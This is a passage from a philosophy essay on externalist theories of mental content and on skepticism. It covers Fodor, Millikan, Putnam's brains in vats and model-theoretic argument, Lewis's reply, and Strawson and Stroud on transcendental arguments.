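Fodor's own solution doesn't mention learning. He noticed that foxes cause thoughts of dogs only because people mistake them for dogs. If dogs stopped causing these thoughts, foxes would stop too. But if you learned to recognize foxes, so that they no longer caused thoughts of dogs, dogs would still cause them. Fodor called this *asymmetric dependence*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* sets out his conditions for a state's meaning *dog*, which are roughly these:

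1. It is a law that dogs cause the state.
2. Anything else that causes it does so only because dogs do, and not the other way round.
3. The dependence holds at the present time, and isn't just a matter of which cause came first.

The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's, in which a bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but the salivating isn't a thought about food.

The main difficulty is explaining why condition 2 would ever hold. The state is presumably some nerve cells firing, and many things can make nerve cells fire. An electrode in the right place would make them fire even if dogs didn't. The obvious explanation for why foxes can cause the firing only because dogs can is that the firing means *dog* and we mistake foxes for dogs. But that explanation relies on the meaning that Fodor set out to explain.

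Fodor's conditions also give the wrong result for Oscar's jug. Oscar can't distinguish XYZ from H2O, so he couldn't stop responding to one without also ceasing to respond to the other. Each response depends on the other, so under those conditions his thought doesn't mean *H2O*. Asymmetric dependence works best for mistakes that the thinker could learn to correct, and Oscar couldn't learn to correct his mistake about the jug.

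### What fed the frog's ancestors

Ruth Millikan started from biology. A damaged heart still has the function of pumping blood, because past hearts spread through the population by pumping blood. If brain states have functions too, they can also fail to perform them.

On her theory, a representation is a message from one system, the producer, to another, the consumer. When something small and dark moves past a frog, its visual system sends a signal, and another system responds by shooting out the tongue. The signal means that food is there, because this response helped the frog's ancestors survive only when there was food to catch. If someone flicks a lead pellet past the frog, its visual system sends the same signal and the frog snaps at the pellet. The signal is false because the pellet isn't food, but the frog has no way to know that.

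A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. They lose a little energy when the alarm is false and may save their lives when it's true. The slap can therefore mean danger even if most alarms are false, as long as it has been right often enough to explain why beavers still respond to it.

Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, used the same idea to answer Kripke's challenge about plus and quus. A male hoverfly intercepts a female by turning at an angle that depends on how fast her image crosses his eye. Countless rules fit every turn hoverflies have made but differ in cases that haven't arisen. Millikan argued that hoverflies have the biological purpose of following the rule that explains how their ancestors caught females, and that the strange exceptions in the other rules don't help explain that success.

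Fodor objected that evolution can't determine so precisely what the frog's signal means. Where frogs evolved, the small dark moving things were all flies, so a frog that snapped at flies would have eaten the same meals as one that snapped at small dark moving things or one that snapped at flies or pellets. If the signal means *small dark moving thing*, the frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a pellet. Millikan can reply that frogs survived because the flies were food, not because they were small and dark.

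Millikan's reply has odd consequences in other cases. Paul Pietroski imagined some color-blind animals, the kimu. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause and that they enjoy, so they climb a hill every morning to see something red. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. The state seems to mean that something is red, but on Millikan's theory it means that there are no snorf around, because the absence of snorf is what helped the kimu's ancestors. She can accept this result, but then what a kimu thinks has little to do with what it can see.

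According to the Causal Theories article, philosophers haven't agreed on how to separate the causes that determine content from those that don't. The three proposals all explain error by starting with correct cases. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, considers this a serious weakness. If nothing is really colored, our experiences of color have always been wrong in the same way, and there are no correct cases to start with. That seems possible, and it would be surprising if a theory of content could rule it out.

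Requiring correct cases is still much weaker than requiring a test, because the thinker does not need to know which cases were correct. Dretske's child may have forgotten her lessons, and the frog never knew anything about its ancestors.

### Whether thinkers can tell that they mean something

If facts about the past or about chemistry help to determine content, a person might be wrong about whether she is thinking anything at all. Millikan accepts this. In the title essay of *White Queen Psychology*, Millikan (1993) argues against "meaning rationalism", her term for the view that we can tell, just by reflecting, whether we mean something by a word and whether two of our words mean the same. She concludes that rationality is not in the head.

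She had already concluded in 1984 that, on her theory, if some molecules came together by chance to form an exact double of you, the double would have no beliefs, because its states would have no history that could give them functions. It would talk as you do and insist that it had beliefs, and it could not discover by reflection that it didn't. Many philosophers think this is a good reason to reject her theory.

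Other externalists accept less exotic cases in which people only seem to themselves to be thinking or saying something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman, Suzy, who points at a snake named Fred and thinks, "That is poisonous." On one common view, Fred himself is part of what she thinks. If she had been hallucinating, she could not have had that thought, though she would have noticed no difference. Some philosophers extend this to words for natural kinds. When we use "water," we presuppose that most of the stuff we apply it to has a common structure. If our lakes had turned out to contain various unrelated liquids, then on this view everyone who said "Water is wet" would have said nothing, though they would have thought they had.

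Externalists don't have to go this far. Putnam thought we could discover that cats are robots. We would then say that we had been wrong about cats, not that the word "cat" had never meant anything. Burge similarly thinks that people can hold a strange theory about almost anything and still be thinking about it.

In *How We Make Our Ideas Clear* (2014), Millikan grants that the best-known externalist theories seem to leave thinkers unable to know what they think or whether they genuinely think. She considers this an "entirely reasonable complaint" and answers it with an account of how experience can test a concept. We can usually identify the same thing in several ways, as we recognize a friend by her face, her voice or her handwriting. If the judgments we reach in these ways keep agreeing, that is evidence that they are all about one real thing, whereas a confused concept tends to produce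 contradictions.

The thinker can use this test herself by looking for contradictions. But it mainly tests whether her concept is clear, and she can pass it without being able to check a particular belief that uses the concept. On Millikan's theory, the concept gets its content from its function, not from the test, so it has that content whether or not she ever looks for contradictions.

### Learning about water from an armchair

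Most externalists think that Oscar can know what he is thinking without doing any chemistry. When he thinks "I believe there is water in the glass," the word "water" gets its content in the same way as when he thinks "There is water in the glass." He can't accidentally credit himself with a belief about XYZ, even though he couldn't tell XYZ from water. Michael McKinsey argued in 1991 that this leads to trouble:

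1. Oscar can know, without investigating the world, that he is thinking that water is wet.
2. If externalism is true, he can deduce from this, using only what he can know by reflection, that certain things exist outside him.
3. So he can know from his armchair that those things exist.

Nearly everyone agrees that this argument is too easy, because if it worked, it would refute a skeptic about the external world in three lines. McKinsey concluded that an externalist who accepts both premises must give up the ordinary view that we have to investigate the world to learn about it. A few philosophers were willing to do that. Sarah Sawyer defended an argument of this kind in 1998, though she later said it seems implausibly quick as an answer to the skeptic.

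Burge's holism provides a reply to line 2 of McKinsey's argument. Burge pointed out that people could have had the idea of water even if there had been no water. Their chemists might have known about hydrogen and oxygen and worked out what the two would form together. So the most we can conclude from Oscar's thought is that either water exists, or he or someone in his community has a theory about H2O. Even this conclusion depends on what we know about actual water, so Oscar couldn't have reached it just by thinking.

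Martin Davies and Crispin Wright accepted that Oscar might know both premises of an argument like this, and its conclusion too, but denied that he could come to know the conclusion *by* making the inference. In an example Wright has used, you see a soccer player kick the ball into the net and conclude that she has scored a goal. If she has scored, a match is in progress. But if you were wondering whether the players were only acting for a film, this reasoning wouldn't help, because you had to assume there was a match to conclude that she had scored. Similarly, if "water" would express nothing unless there were water, Oscar needs a reason to believe that water exists before he can rely on his belief that he is thinking about it.

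Jessica Brown objected that this reply assumes a demanding view of knowledge. Perhaps Oscar knows what he is thinking as long as he is reliable in the circumstances he is likely to be in, which don't include a world without water. Davies can answer that the possibility of such a world becomes relevant once somebody asks whether there is any water, as a skeptic does.

Even if McKinsey's deduction succeeded, it wouldn't give Oscar a test for his beliefs about water. He could learn from it that there is water, or that somebody has a theory of it, but not what is in the jug.

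### Reference and knowledge

Some externalists think that causes and functions aren't enough, and that a thinker must also be in a position to get things right. In *Fixing Reference* (2015), Imogen Dickie argues that a group of beliefs is about an object when the way the thinker justifies them converges on that object. Beliefs justified in this way will match the object unless the thinker is unlucky, and when they match, it isn't just good luck. If you are watching a bird on a fence, your eyes follow that bird and no other, so your beliefs about its color and size will normally match it. If somebody has dyed its feathers, you are unlucky, but you are still thinking about that bird.

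Dickie starts from the premises that a belief about an object is true if the object is as the belief represents it, and that justifying a belief is a way of getting to the truth. She concludes that if your way of justifying certain beliefs leads you to the truth about an object, those beliefs are about that object. Oscar's dealings with water lead him to truths about H2O, so on this view his beliefs are about H2O, and his mistake about the jug is bad luck.

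In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Timothy Williamson revises Davidson's principle of charity. On his version, the correct interpretation is the one on which the speaker *knows* the most, rather than the one on which most of his beliefs are true. Suppose a man looks at a woman's face and decides, from a worthless theory of faces, that she is generous, musical and afraid of horses. He is wrong about all of this, but the description happens to fit a stranger in another country. If we counted true beliefs, we might have to say that his word "she" refers to the stranger. But he can't know anything about the stranger in this way, while he can know that the woman is standing in front of him. Williamson rightly concludes that "she" refers to the woman he is looking at.

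Both views restore part of the second premise, because they hold that a person can think about a thing only if she has some way of getting justified beliefs, or knowledge, about it. She must be able to use this method herself, though it may consist of relying on other people. But the method can fail through bad luck, she may be unable to prove that it works, and it doesn't have to cover everything she can think about the thing. Someone who watched the coin go into the steel box can know that it was a coin, that somebody shook it and that it went into the furnace. All of this knowledge is about the same coin, so he can think that this coin landed heads, although he has no way to justify that belief.

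Williamson's view is the more serious threat to a skeptic. If nobody could know anything, no interpretation would give the speaker any knowledge, so knowledge couldn't settle what anyone was thinking about. Someone who accepts the view and admits that we have definite thoughts must therefore accept that knowledge is possible. But the example of the woman's face supports the view only if people can gain knowledge by looking, which the skeptic hasn't granted. The skeptic can say that "she" refers to the woman in front of the man because he is looking at her, whether or not looking gives him any knowledge of her.

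## Whether we could be wrong about almost everything and never know

In 1750 nobody could have shown Oscar that the liquid in his jug wasn't water. A skeptic can ask whether we might all be in his position about nearly everything we believe. Hilary Putnam, who invented Oscar, gave two arguments that we couldn't be. He argued that we can't be brains in vats whose experience comes from a computer, and that a theory that passes every possible test can't be false. The second claim, if it is right, supports the premise that a truth-condition needs a possible test.

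### The brain's word "brain"

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam asks you to imagine that a scientist has removed your brain, put it in a vat of nutrients and connected its nerve endings to a computer. The computer gives you exactly the experiences you would have had anyway. When you try to raise your hand, you see and feel it go up. Putnam then changes the story so that there is no scientist. All thinking beings are brains in vats and always have been, and the universe happens to contain only them and the machinery that maintains them.

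Wright (1992), in *On Putnam's Proof That We Are Not Brains-in-a-Vat*, explains why the changes matter. The scientist might have no wish to deceive you and might feed you accurate news about the world, so most of your beliefs could be true in the original story. In the revised story there are no hands or trees for your beliefs to be right about. A skeptic can therefore argue quite simply:

1. If you know that you have hands, you are in a position to know that you aren't a brain in a vat.
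2. You can't know that you aren't a brain in a vat, because your experience would be the same if you were.
3. So you don't know that you have hands.

Putnam argued that you can know you aren't a brain in a vat. He relied on a *causal constraint* on reference: nobody can refer to trees without some causal contact with trees, or with things that could be used to describe them. Brueckner (2005), in *Cartesian Skepticism, Content Externalism, and Self-Knowledge*, gives the example of a Martian who looks at a blob of paint and forms an image exactly like your image of a palm tree. If neither he nor anyone he has dealt with has ever had anything to do with trees, his image isn't an image of a palm tree. The constraint leaves open which kind of contact is enough for reference, so Putnam didn't need to solve the problems about foxes and frogs that complete causal theories face.

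The creature in Putnam's story is a brain and it is in a vat, but neither fact had anything to do with how it came to use the words "brain" and "vat." So a person can reason as follows:

1. If I am a brain in a vat, my word "brain" does not refer to brains.
2. My word "brain" refers to brains.
3. So I am not a brain in a vat.

This argument works only in the first person. If we replace "I" with "Crispin Wright," the second line no longer follows from the way we use our own words, because Wright might be speaking a different language from ours. Wright points out that he could be a brain in a vat in a vault of the British Museum.

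Putnam suggested several things that the words of a brain in a vat might refer to, including the features of the computer program that cause its experiences. If the words refer to those features, the brain's sentence "A palm tree is near" is true when the program is running the part that produces palm-tree experiences. That part is running when the brain says this, so the brain is right. Brueckner concludes that describing the brain as massively deceived was a mistake.

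Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, doubts that we can show many of the brain's seemingly false beliefs to be true in this way. Suppose the brain thinks "I am in Vienna," and its word "Vienna" refers to part of the program. The brain isn't in that part of the program, so it is still wrong unless its word "in" also refers to something unusual. Nobody has a causal theory of reference that covers words like "in." This seems right, but the first line of the argument requires only that the brain's word "brain" not refer to brains, not that the brain be mostly right.

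The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a more serious problem for that line, raised by Gary Ebbs. If Oscar learned that his lakes had always contained XYZ, he would still say that "water" refers to water, and he would add that water is XYZ. Similarly, someone who seriously supposed that she had always been a brain in a vat would still use her own word to say what it refers to, so she would say that "brain" refers to brains even if she is a brain in a vat. The first line seems obvious when we picture the brain from outside and compare its words with ours, but she is supposed to be asking about her own words.

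### Whether I may rely on my own words

The second line, that my word "brain" refers to brains, looks trivial. Philosophers call this way of saying what a word refers to *disquotation*, because we drop the quotation marks and use the word.

In 1986, Anthony Brueckner questioned whether we can use disquotation here. If I don't yet know whether I'm a brain in a vat, then I don't know whether I speak English or vat-English, the brain's language, which sounds just like English. I can show that the sentence "I am not a brain in a vat" is true in either case. If I speak English, I'm not a brain in a vat. If I speak vat-English, the sentence means roughly that I'm not one piece of the program inside another, which is also true. But this shows only that the sentence is true. To conclude that I'm not a brain in a vat, I also need to know what the sentence means.

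David Christensen replied that disquotation works in both languages. I can speak my language without knowing which of the two it is, and whichever it is, I can use its words to say what they refer to. Wright compares this to knowing that "the Scarlet Pimpernel" refers to the Scarlet Pimpernel without knowing who he is.

*Additional reflections on Putnam, Wright and Brains in Vats* defends the step from the sentence to its meaning by looking at the skeptic's claim, which is that I can't know that I'm not a brain in a vat *even if I'm not one*. So we can answer her by considering the case in which I'm not. In that case I speak English and understand the sentence, so by showing that it's true I learn that I'm not a brain in a vat. This is a good answer to a skeptic who makes that claim, but it will be less satisfying to someone who wants to know which case they are actually in.

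People often object that a brain in a vat could convince itself with the same argument. Thorpe and Wright, in *Putnam's Proof Revisited*, consider this objection confused. The brain could use the same words, but they would express a different argument, perhaps about the computer program that produces its experiences, and that argument's conclusion might well be true. If I worry that I have proved only what the brain proves, I am worrying that I might be a brain in a vat, and I couldn't have that worry if I were one.

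The argument might still beg the question. Davies and Wright thought Oscar would do this if he inferred that water exists from the fact that he has thoughts about water. Thorpe and Wright describe a similar case, in which a zoologist with malaria seems to see a jaguar and wonders whether she is hallucinating. She can't reassure herself by reasoning that she had a thought about that cat, so the cat must exist.

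They think Putnam's argument avoids the fault in the zoologist's as long as a brain in a vat would have *some* thoughts. The skeptical hypothesis then casts doubt on which thoughts I have but not on whether I have any, and I can still assume that my words refer to what I use them to refer to. If the brain couldn't think at all, Putnam's argument would have the same fault. Their verdict on the charge of begging the question is the Scottish "not proven," because they say they have found no evidence for the second line except that the skeptic isn't disputing it.

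They also give the skeptic a dilemma. If I understand the hypothesis that I'm a brain in a vat, then I can refer to brains, and the argument succeeds. If I don't understand it, I have nothing to worry about. Like the argument from meaning, this uses the fact that we understand a doubt to answer it. But it answers only doubts that we couldn't understand if they were true.

### Starting from what we know about brains

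Putnam said that his argument was neither empirical nor a priori but had elements of both. Ebbs takes this seriously, and thinks it is a mistake to set aside all our beliefs about the world and then try to prove that we aren't brains in vats. As Putnam later put it, the skeptic's picture of computers and brains is "simply stolen from our world picture." People had to discover, for example, that we think with our brains; Aristotle thought the brain cooled the blood. Someone who gave up everything we have learned about brains would have no reason to believe that a brain in a vat could have any experiences, let alone ones like ours.

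If we keep our ordinary beliefs, both premises of the argument have good support. We know roughly how people come to refer to brains, and we know that a brain without that kind of history couldn't refer to them. On Ebbs's reading, "I am a brain in a vat" is like "All general statements are false," which seems possible until you notice that it is itself a general statement.

Brueckner and Ebbs continued to disagree about whether a person can coherently worry that she doesn't know what she is thinking. Brueckner thought she could in some skeptical contexts. Ebbs thinks the skeptical hypotheses behind this worry only seem intelligible.

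Ebbs's reading makes the argument easier to defend, but the argument then works against fewer skeptics. It works against a skeptic who uses our own beliefs about brains to show that we don't know anything, because those beliefs also imply that her hypothesis is false. But it gives someone who has already suspended judgment about brains no reason to reject the hypothesis. A modern Sextus could borrow the neuroscience, as the ancient one borrowed the Stoic theory of concepts, and decline to believe either the hypothesis or its denial.

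### A brain removed last night

Wright shows that Putnam's reasoning extends to any hypothesis that would change what even one of my words refers to. If the hypothesis were true, a word like "tree" wouldn't refer to trees in my language. It does, so the hypothesis is false. To avoid this argument, a skeptic needs a hypothesis that doesn't change how our words got their meanings, and the easiest way is to suppose that things went wrong only recently.

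Suppose you lived an ordinary life until yesterday. Last night scientists removed your brain and connected it to a computer, then accidentally destroyed almost everything else in the world. You learned the word "tree" from trees, so it still refers to trees. When you think there is a tree outside the window, you are wrong, as you are about nearly everything else you believe about the present state of the world. Your word "brain" also still refers to brains, so the first line of Putnam's argument is false of you. Brueckner accepts that the argument can't rule out this possibility.

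If you stayed in the vat long enough, your words might come to refer to something else, but Wright uses another example to explain why this wouldn't help. Suppose you are afraid that someone will secretly move you to an exact duplicate of the earth. After ten years there, your word "Edinburgh" would refer to the city on that planet. You might reassure yourself that you haven't lived there for ten years, because people who have don't use "Edinburgh" to refer to Edinburgh, and you do. You could repeat these words every year for the rest of your life and always say something true, whether or not anyone had moved you. But once a move had changed what your words meant, you would no longer be using them to deny what you are afraid of now. Putnam's story doesn't have this problem, because a brain that has always been in a vat never used its words with any other meaning.

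For a long time, many philosophers thought that the recent version made Putnam's argument irrelevant to skepticism. Thorpe (2018) disagreed. The recent version leaves your beliefs about last week alone. If you know that last week nobody could remove a brain without destroying it, or was anywhere near being able to, then you have an excellent reason to think that nobody did it last night. You can't use this reason against Putnam's story, because if you had always been in a vat, you would never have been in a position to learn anything about surgery. So the skeptic has to choose between a story that Putnam's argument excludes and one that ordinary knowledge excludes. (Christensen had thought that the two stories were equally threatening.)

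Thorpe and Wright set out three conditions for a skeptical hypothesis that would avoid this choice:

- You would still have the concepts needed to state it if it were true.
- It would undermine any knowledge that you might use against it.
- It would offer some explanation of your experience.

The last condition excludes the bare suggestion that all your beliefs about the world are false even though your experience fits them perfectly. They compare this to a murder investigation in which the evidence points to Jon. A detective has no reason to change her mind if a colleague merely says that perhaps Jon didn't do it, but she does if the colleague points out that Jon has a violent twin who could have taken his knife.

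Thorpe and Wright then describe a hypothesis that may meet all three conditions. Scientists removed your brain a few years ago, recently enough that your words still refer to what they used to. Everything you believe about the limits of brain surgery came from the computer after that. They don't say whether the hypothesis does meet the conditions, but it is hard to see which one it fails. If it were true, many of your beliefs would still be true, such as those about your childhood. You would be wrong about the present and the last few years, but not about almost everything.

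### Truths we might be unable to think

Thomas Nagel thought that even if Putnam's argument works, it only makes the skeptic change her words. She can no longer say that perhaps she is a brain in a vat, but she can say, "Perhaps I cannot even think the truth of what I am," since she may lack the concepts and have no way to acquire them. Wright thinks this explains why so many people find Putnam's argument unsatisfying. We can have a thought about the brains that they can't have about themselves, and that thought makes all their inquiries look rather pathetic. We would like to know that there is no such thought about us.

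The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an externalist reply from Ebbs. If we learned Danish or Chinese, we would probably acquire some new concepts. But speakers of those languages live in the same space and time as we do and deal with many of the same kinds of things, so we have no reason to expect their concepts to show that ours are hopelessly limited. Truths could be as far beyond us as ours are beyond the brains only if someone used words for things that we couldn't describe in terms of anything we can locate in space and time. According to Ebbs, an externalist who takes the causal constraint seriously can't make sense of this.

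Thorpe and Wright answer that we can describe the possibility in very general terms. There might be states of affairs that we can't refer to or think about, and that would matter enormously to us if we knew of them. This description uses only the concepts of thinking, referring and mattering, and it isn't clear that being in that situation would deprive us of them. Putnam argued in 1994 that any fuller description would need concepts such as cause and space, which the brains in his story don't have. But a person doesn't need a fuller description to believe that there are things she can't describe. If the brains have the concept of reference, one of them could think that there are things it can't refer to, and it would be right. We seem to be able to think the same about ourselves, though this too depends on how an externalist explains the concept of reference.

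Thorpe and Wright point out that this possibility would be ignorance, not error. We could be right about trees, coins and rain and still be missing something important about the universe. So Nagel's worry, as they understand it, doesn't bring back the claim that most of our beliefs are false.

Putnam's argument also doesn't help anyone decide which of her beliefs are true. Someone who has proved that she hasn't always been a brain in a vat still doesn't know whether the distant tower is round. A medieval astronomer could have used the argument just as well as we can, and he would still have believed that the stars were fixed to a sphere.

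### Changing what every word refers to

Putnam's second argument is against what he called *metaphysical realism*, which implies that even an ideal theory might be false. An ideal theory passes every test anyone could carry out and has the other virtues we look for in a theory, such as simplicity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* explains that if metaphysical realism is true, all our beliefs about the world could be false. Putnam tried to show that nothing could make an ideal theory false.

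We begin with a simpler result. Suppose the world contains only a cat called Felix, a dog called Rex, and an oak. Rex chases Felix, and nothing else chases anything. The middle column gives the usual interpretation of a small language, and the right-hand column gives a new interpretation.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Felix" | the cat | the dog |
| "Rex" | the dog | the oak |
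| "Oak" | the oak | the cat |
| "is a cat" | applies to the cat | applies to the dog |
| "is a dog" | applies to the dog | applies to the oak |
| "is a tree" | applies to the oak | applies to the cat |
| "chases" | relates the dog to the cat | relates the oak to the dog |

On the new interpretation, "Rex chases Felix" is about the oak and the dog. It is still true, because "chases" now relates the oak to the dog. "Felix chases Rex" is still false, because "chases" doesn't relate the dog to the oak. "Every dog chases a cat" is still true, because "is a dog" now applies only to the oak, "chases" relates the oak to the dog, and "is a cat" applies to the dog.

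This happens because we have reinterpreted the names and the predicates in the same way. Let h be the rule that takes the cat to the dog, the dog to the oak and the oak to the cat. A name that used to refer to x now refers to h(x), and a predicate that used to apply to x now applies to h(x). So a sentence of the form "a is F" is true on the new interpretation exactly when it was true on the old one. The same goes for relations, and for sentences with "every" and "some," since h leaves nothing out. We could do this with any number of things. So even a complete list of the true sentences of a language wouldn't settle what its words refer to.

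False sentences stayed false in this example, but Putnam needed a way to make a false theory true, which is also easy. Take the theory that Felix is a cat, Rex is a dog, and Felix chases Rex and not the other way round. It is false as we understand it, but true if we interpret "chases" to mean "is chased by" and leave the other words alone.

A consistent theory is generally true of some structure, which is a collection of objects, such as numbers, with suitable groupings and relations among them. If the world has enough things in it, we can pair each object with a different thing and give the things the same groupings and relations. If we then interpret the theory's words as standing for these things, groupings and relations, the whole theory is true. This is the *model-theoretic argument*, named after the branch of logic that studies such structures. Lewis remarks that the logic behind it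 is fairly trivial, and that it fails only for inconsistent theories and worlds with too few things in them.

Putnam then asked what would make such an interpretation the wrong one. If we intend only that our words refer to whatever makes our theory true, any interpretation that makes it true is as good as any other, and an ideal theory can't be false.

Suppose that an ideal theory includes the statement that the melted coin landed heads, but the coin landed tails. We can interpret "landed heads" as applying to every coin that landed heads and also to this one. If we adjust a few other expressions to match, such as "head side up," the theory is true on this interpretation. On Putnam's view, the theorist has made no mistake, because nothing about our use of "landed heads" excludes this coin. This argument would be a new defense of the premise that a truth-condition needs a possible test.

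### What else might settle reference

Lewis found Putnam's conclusion so incredible that he compared the argument to a proof that there are no people. He was sure something was wrong with Putnam's argument and wanted to find out what.

Lewis's diagnosis starts with a detective who uses the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. This can work because the words in the description, such as "murder," already refer to something, and the detective can be wrong if nobody fits it. But if we try to introduce every word at once in this way, no word has a settled reference that could prevent our descriptions from being true. Lewis concluded that something besides our descriptions must help determine what our words refer to.

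Michael Devitt's candidate was causation. "Felix" refers to the cat because people first gave the name to the cat and passed it on, and the dog had no part in this. Lewis preferred to appeal to differences among the things themselves. He thought that some groupings mark real similarities in nature and that most don't. All silver things have something in common, whereas the coffee in a cup, a nearby sparrow and somebody's left shoe make up a miscellaneous mess. Other things being equal, our words refer to the more natural groupings. "Landed heads" therefore applies to the coins that landed heads, and not to those coins plus one that landed tails. (Lewis took the idea from G. H. Merrill, who recommended it to realists but, as the University of Manchester's *Letter of the month September 2018* (2018) notes, didn't endorse it himself.)

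Lewis's proposal deals well with the coin, but less clearly with Felix and Rex, since being chased by something seems just as natural a relation as chasing it. Lewis also required an interpretation to fit the rest of what we say, much of which may be about causes. But according to *Humility and Constraints on O-Language*, he later in effect conceded that words could have more than one candidate referent even if only perfectly natural properties were eligible. This didn't worry him. In *Putnam's Paradox*, van Fraassen calls Lewis's position "anti-nominalism" because it requires the world itself to divide classes into natural and arbitrary ones, a division many philosophers don't believe in.

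Putnam replied that all such proposals are just more theory. If Devitt says that "Felix" refers to whatever causes people to use it in a certain way, he has added a sentence to his theory, and we can reinterpret the word "causes" in that sentence along with everything else. On the new interpretation, "causes" stands for some relation between the dog and people's use of "Felix," so Devitt's sentence comes out true even though "Felix" still refers to the dog. We can reinterpret Lewis's word "natural" in the same way.

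Lewis and Devitt replied that Putnam had misunderstood their proposal. On Devitt's view, causation itself connects "Felix" with the cat, whether or not anybody has a theory about it. So the right interpretation has to fit the actual causal relations, and an interpretation could make the sentence about causes true without fitting them.

This reply seems correct, but it can't end the argument. Putnam can always ask what the words "actual causal relations" refer to, and if Devitt answers by citing causal relations again, he seems to beg the question. As Lewis says, the rules of debate favor whoever keeps asking. But Devitt's account could be true even though he can't win the debate, and his words could refer to causal relations because of the very relations he describes. Similarly, even if the skeptic's circle keeps us from justifying a method, that doesn't show the method is unreliable.

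Putnam also needed causal contact for his argument about brains in vats. If a causal constraint can't exclude any interpretation, we can interpret the brain's word "brain" as referring to brains, and the first line of that argument fails. Lewis allowed that Putnam could still use the causal theory because he thought it a good theory, but then Devitt should be able to use it for the same reason.

### If every ideal theory were true

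If the model-theoretic argument worked, we would seem to have a criterion of truth, because anything that belonged to an ideal theory would be true. But the criterion would be hard to use, since nobody has an ideal theory and we often can't tell which of our present beliefs would be part of one.

The criterion would also make far too many theories true. Lewis pointed out that the proof never uses the assumption that the theory is ideal. It needs only a consistent theory and a large enough world, so it would apply to the theory that Felix chases Rex even if anyone watching could see that he doesn't. Lewis suggested that Putnam might have meant that our words refer to whatever would make some future ideal theory true, which would limit the conclusion to ideal theories. But there could be two ideal theories, one on which the melted coin landed heads and one on which it landed tails, and no test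 could favor either. Each would be true on its own interpretation, so a person who accepted one and a person who accepted the other would only seem to disagree.

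## From the fact that we think to the existence of a criterion

Putnam's arguments didn't give us a usable criterion of truth. The reversed argument from meaning tries to establish one from the fact that we think:

1. We have thoughts with content.
2. We couldn't have them unless some method could tell true thoughts from false ones.
3. So there is such a method.

Immanuel Kant gave the best-known early arguments of this transcendental kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* explains one that starts from our awareness that our experiences come in an order, such as a pleasure followed by a pain. Kant argued that we couldn't be aware of this order unless we were also aware of something that lasted from one experience to the next. Since we find nothing lasting within ourselves, he concluded that we must perceive lasting things outside us.

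### Strawson's argument about objects

P. F. Strawson revived this kind of argument in *Individuals* (1959). Suppose you leave an umbrella in the hall in the morning and find it there in the evening. You assume that it's the same umbrella and that it stood there all day. A skeptic suggests that perhaps it stopped existing when you shut the door, and a new one just like it appeared when you came home. Strawson's reply, as Ehring, in *Transcendental Arguments*, reconstructs it, goes roughly like this:

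1. We think of the world as containing objects in a single system of space and time.
2. We couldn't think of it this way unless we could sometimes recognize an object as one we had come across before.
3. We couldn't do that without criteria for sameness that objects can meet, and often do.
4. So objects continue to exist when nobody perceives them.

Your criteria for the umbrella might be that it has the same bent rib, is where you left it, and was in a house nobody else has a key to. Strawson thought the skeptic's doubt makes sense only to someone who already thinks of objects in this way. He wrote that the skeptic "pretends to accept a conceptual scheme" but quietly rejects one of the conditions for using it.

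### What satisfied criteria leave open

Barry Stroud objected in 1968 that the fourth line doesn't follow. Greenberg, in *Transcendental Arguments*, gives the example of the criteria people used in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries to identify witches. Many women met these criteria, but none of them was a witch. Similarly, an umbrella could meet all your criteria and still have come into existence a minute ago.

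To close the gap, Strawson would have to add that if we know our best criteria for sameness are met, then we know that objects continue to exist unperceived. Stroud pointed out that the argument would then contain a version of the verification principle, that if we understand talk about objects, we can sometimes find out whether they exist unperceived. But anyone who accepts this principle can answer the skeptic without Strawson's claims about space, time and recognition. The skeptic says that nobody could know whether objects exist unperceived. By the principle, if nobody could know this, the skeptic's claim would make no sense, so if the claim makes sense, it's false.

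Even with the principle, Strawson can reach his fourth line only by adding the premise that we sometimes know that our best criteria are met. As Stroud noticed, this premise is about what has actually happened, not about how we think, so a skeptic could deny it without rejecting the concepts that make his doubt meaningful.

Greenberg doubts that every transcendental argument depends on the verification principle. Such arguments usually conclude something very general, for example that some objects exist unperceived, and they allow that we can be wrong about any particular object, such as an umbrella. Kant also started from experience, whereas the principle is about which sentences have meaning. These are fair points in defence of Kant, but they don't help the argument from meaning. That argument starts from content, and its second line is already a version of the verification principle. Arguing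 from the fact that we think to the existence of a criterion therefore gives the second line no new support.

### Whether believing in a test would be enough

Stroud's other objection is more general. Suppose someone argues that we couldn't think unless a certain claim were true. The skeptic can answer that it's enough if we *believe* the claim, or if it looks true to us. To think of the world as we do, perhaps we only have to believe that objects exist unperceived. And to have thoughts, perhaps we only have to believe that we have a method for telling true ones from false ones.

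In one test used in witch trials, people threw the accused woman into water and took it as a sign of guilt if she floated. They could disagree about whether a woman had floated, and change their minds about her guilt when she sank. They were certainly thinking, although their test detected no witches. But they also had good tests for other things, such as whether a woman was wet, so the example doesn't show that people could think if *all* their tests were as bad as this one.

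The skeptic's answer, that we only have to believe a condition of thought holds, also doesn't work for every condition. Descartes argued that he must exist, since he was thinking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* points out that this has the form of a transcendental argument and doesn't need the verification principle. The skeptic can't reply that Descartes only had to believe he existed, because he would have to exist to believe it.

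Content might be a similar case. The belief that we have a method is itself a thought with content. If thoughts could have content only because there was a method, this belief would need the method too, so it couldn't take the method's place. A skeptic therefore has to deny that content depends on a method. He may well be right, but he needs a reason specific to content, and Stroud's general formula doesn't supply one.

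Schüz (2023), in *Rehabilitating Transcendental Arguments*, objects more broadly that Stroud needs a reason that covers every possible transcendental argument, because he said that the skeptic can "always" give this answer. Stroud later explained that he didn't see how we could cross a "bridge of necessity" from facts about how we think to facts about the rest of the world, but he accepted that we can discover necessary connections between ways of thinking. Stern (2007), in *Transcendental Arguments*, asks why those should be any easier to discover. I may know that I'm in pain just by feeling it, but I can't find out in that way that nobody could think one thing without also thinking another.

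Schüz concludes that Stroud needs a transcendental argument of his own:

1. We ascribe beliefs about the world to people.
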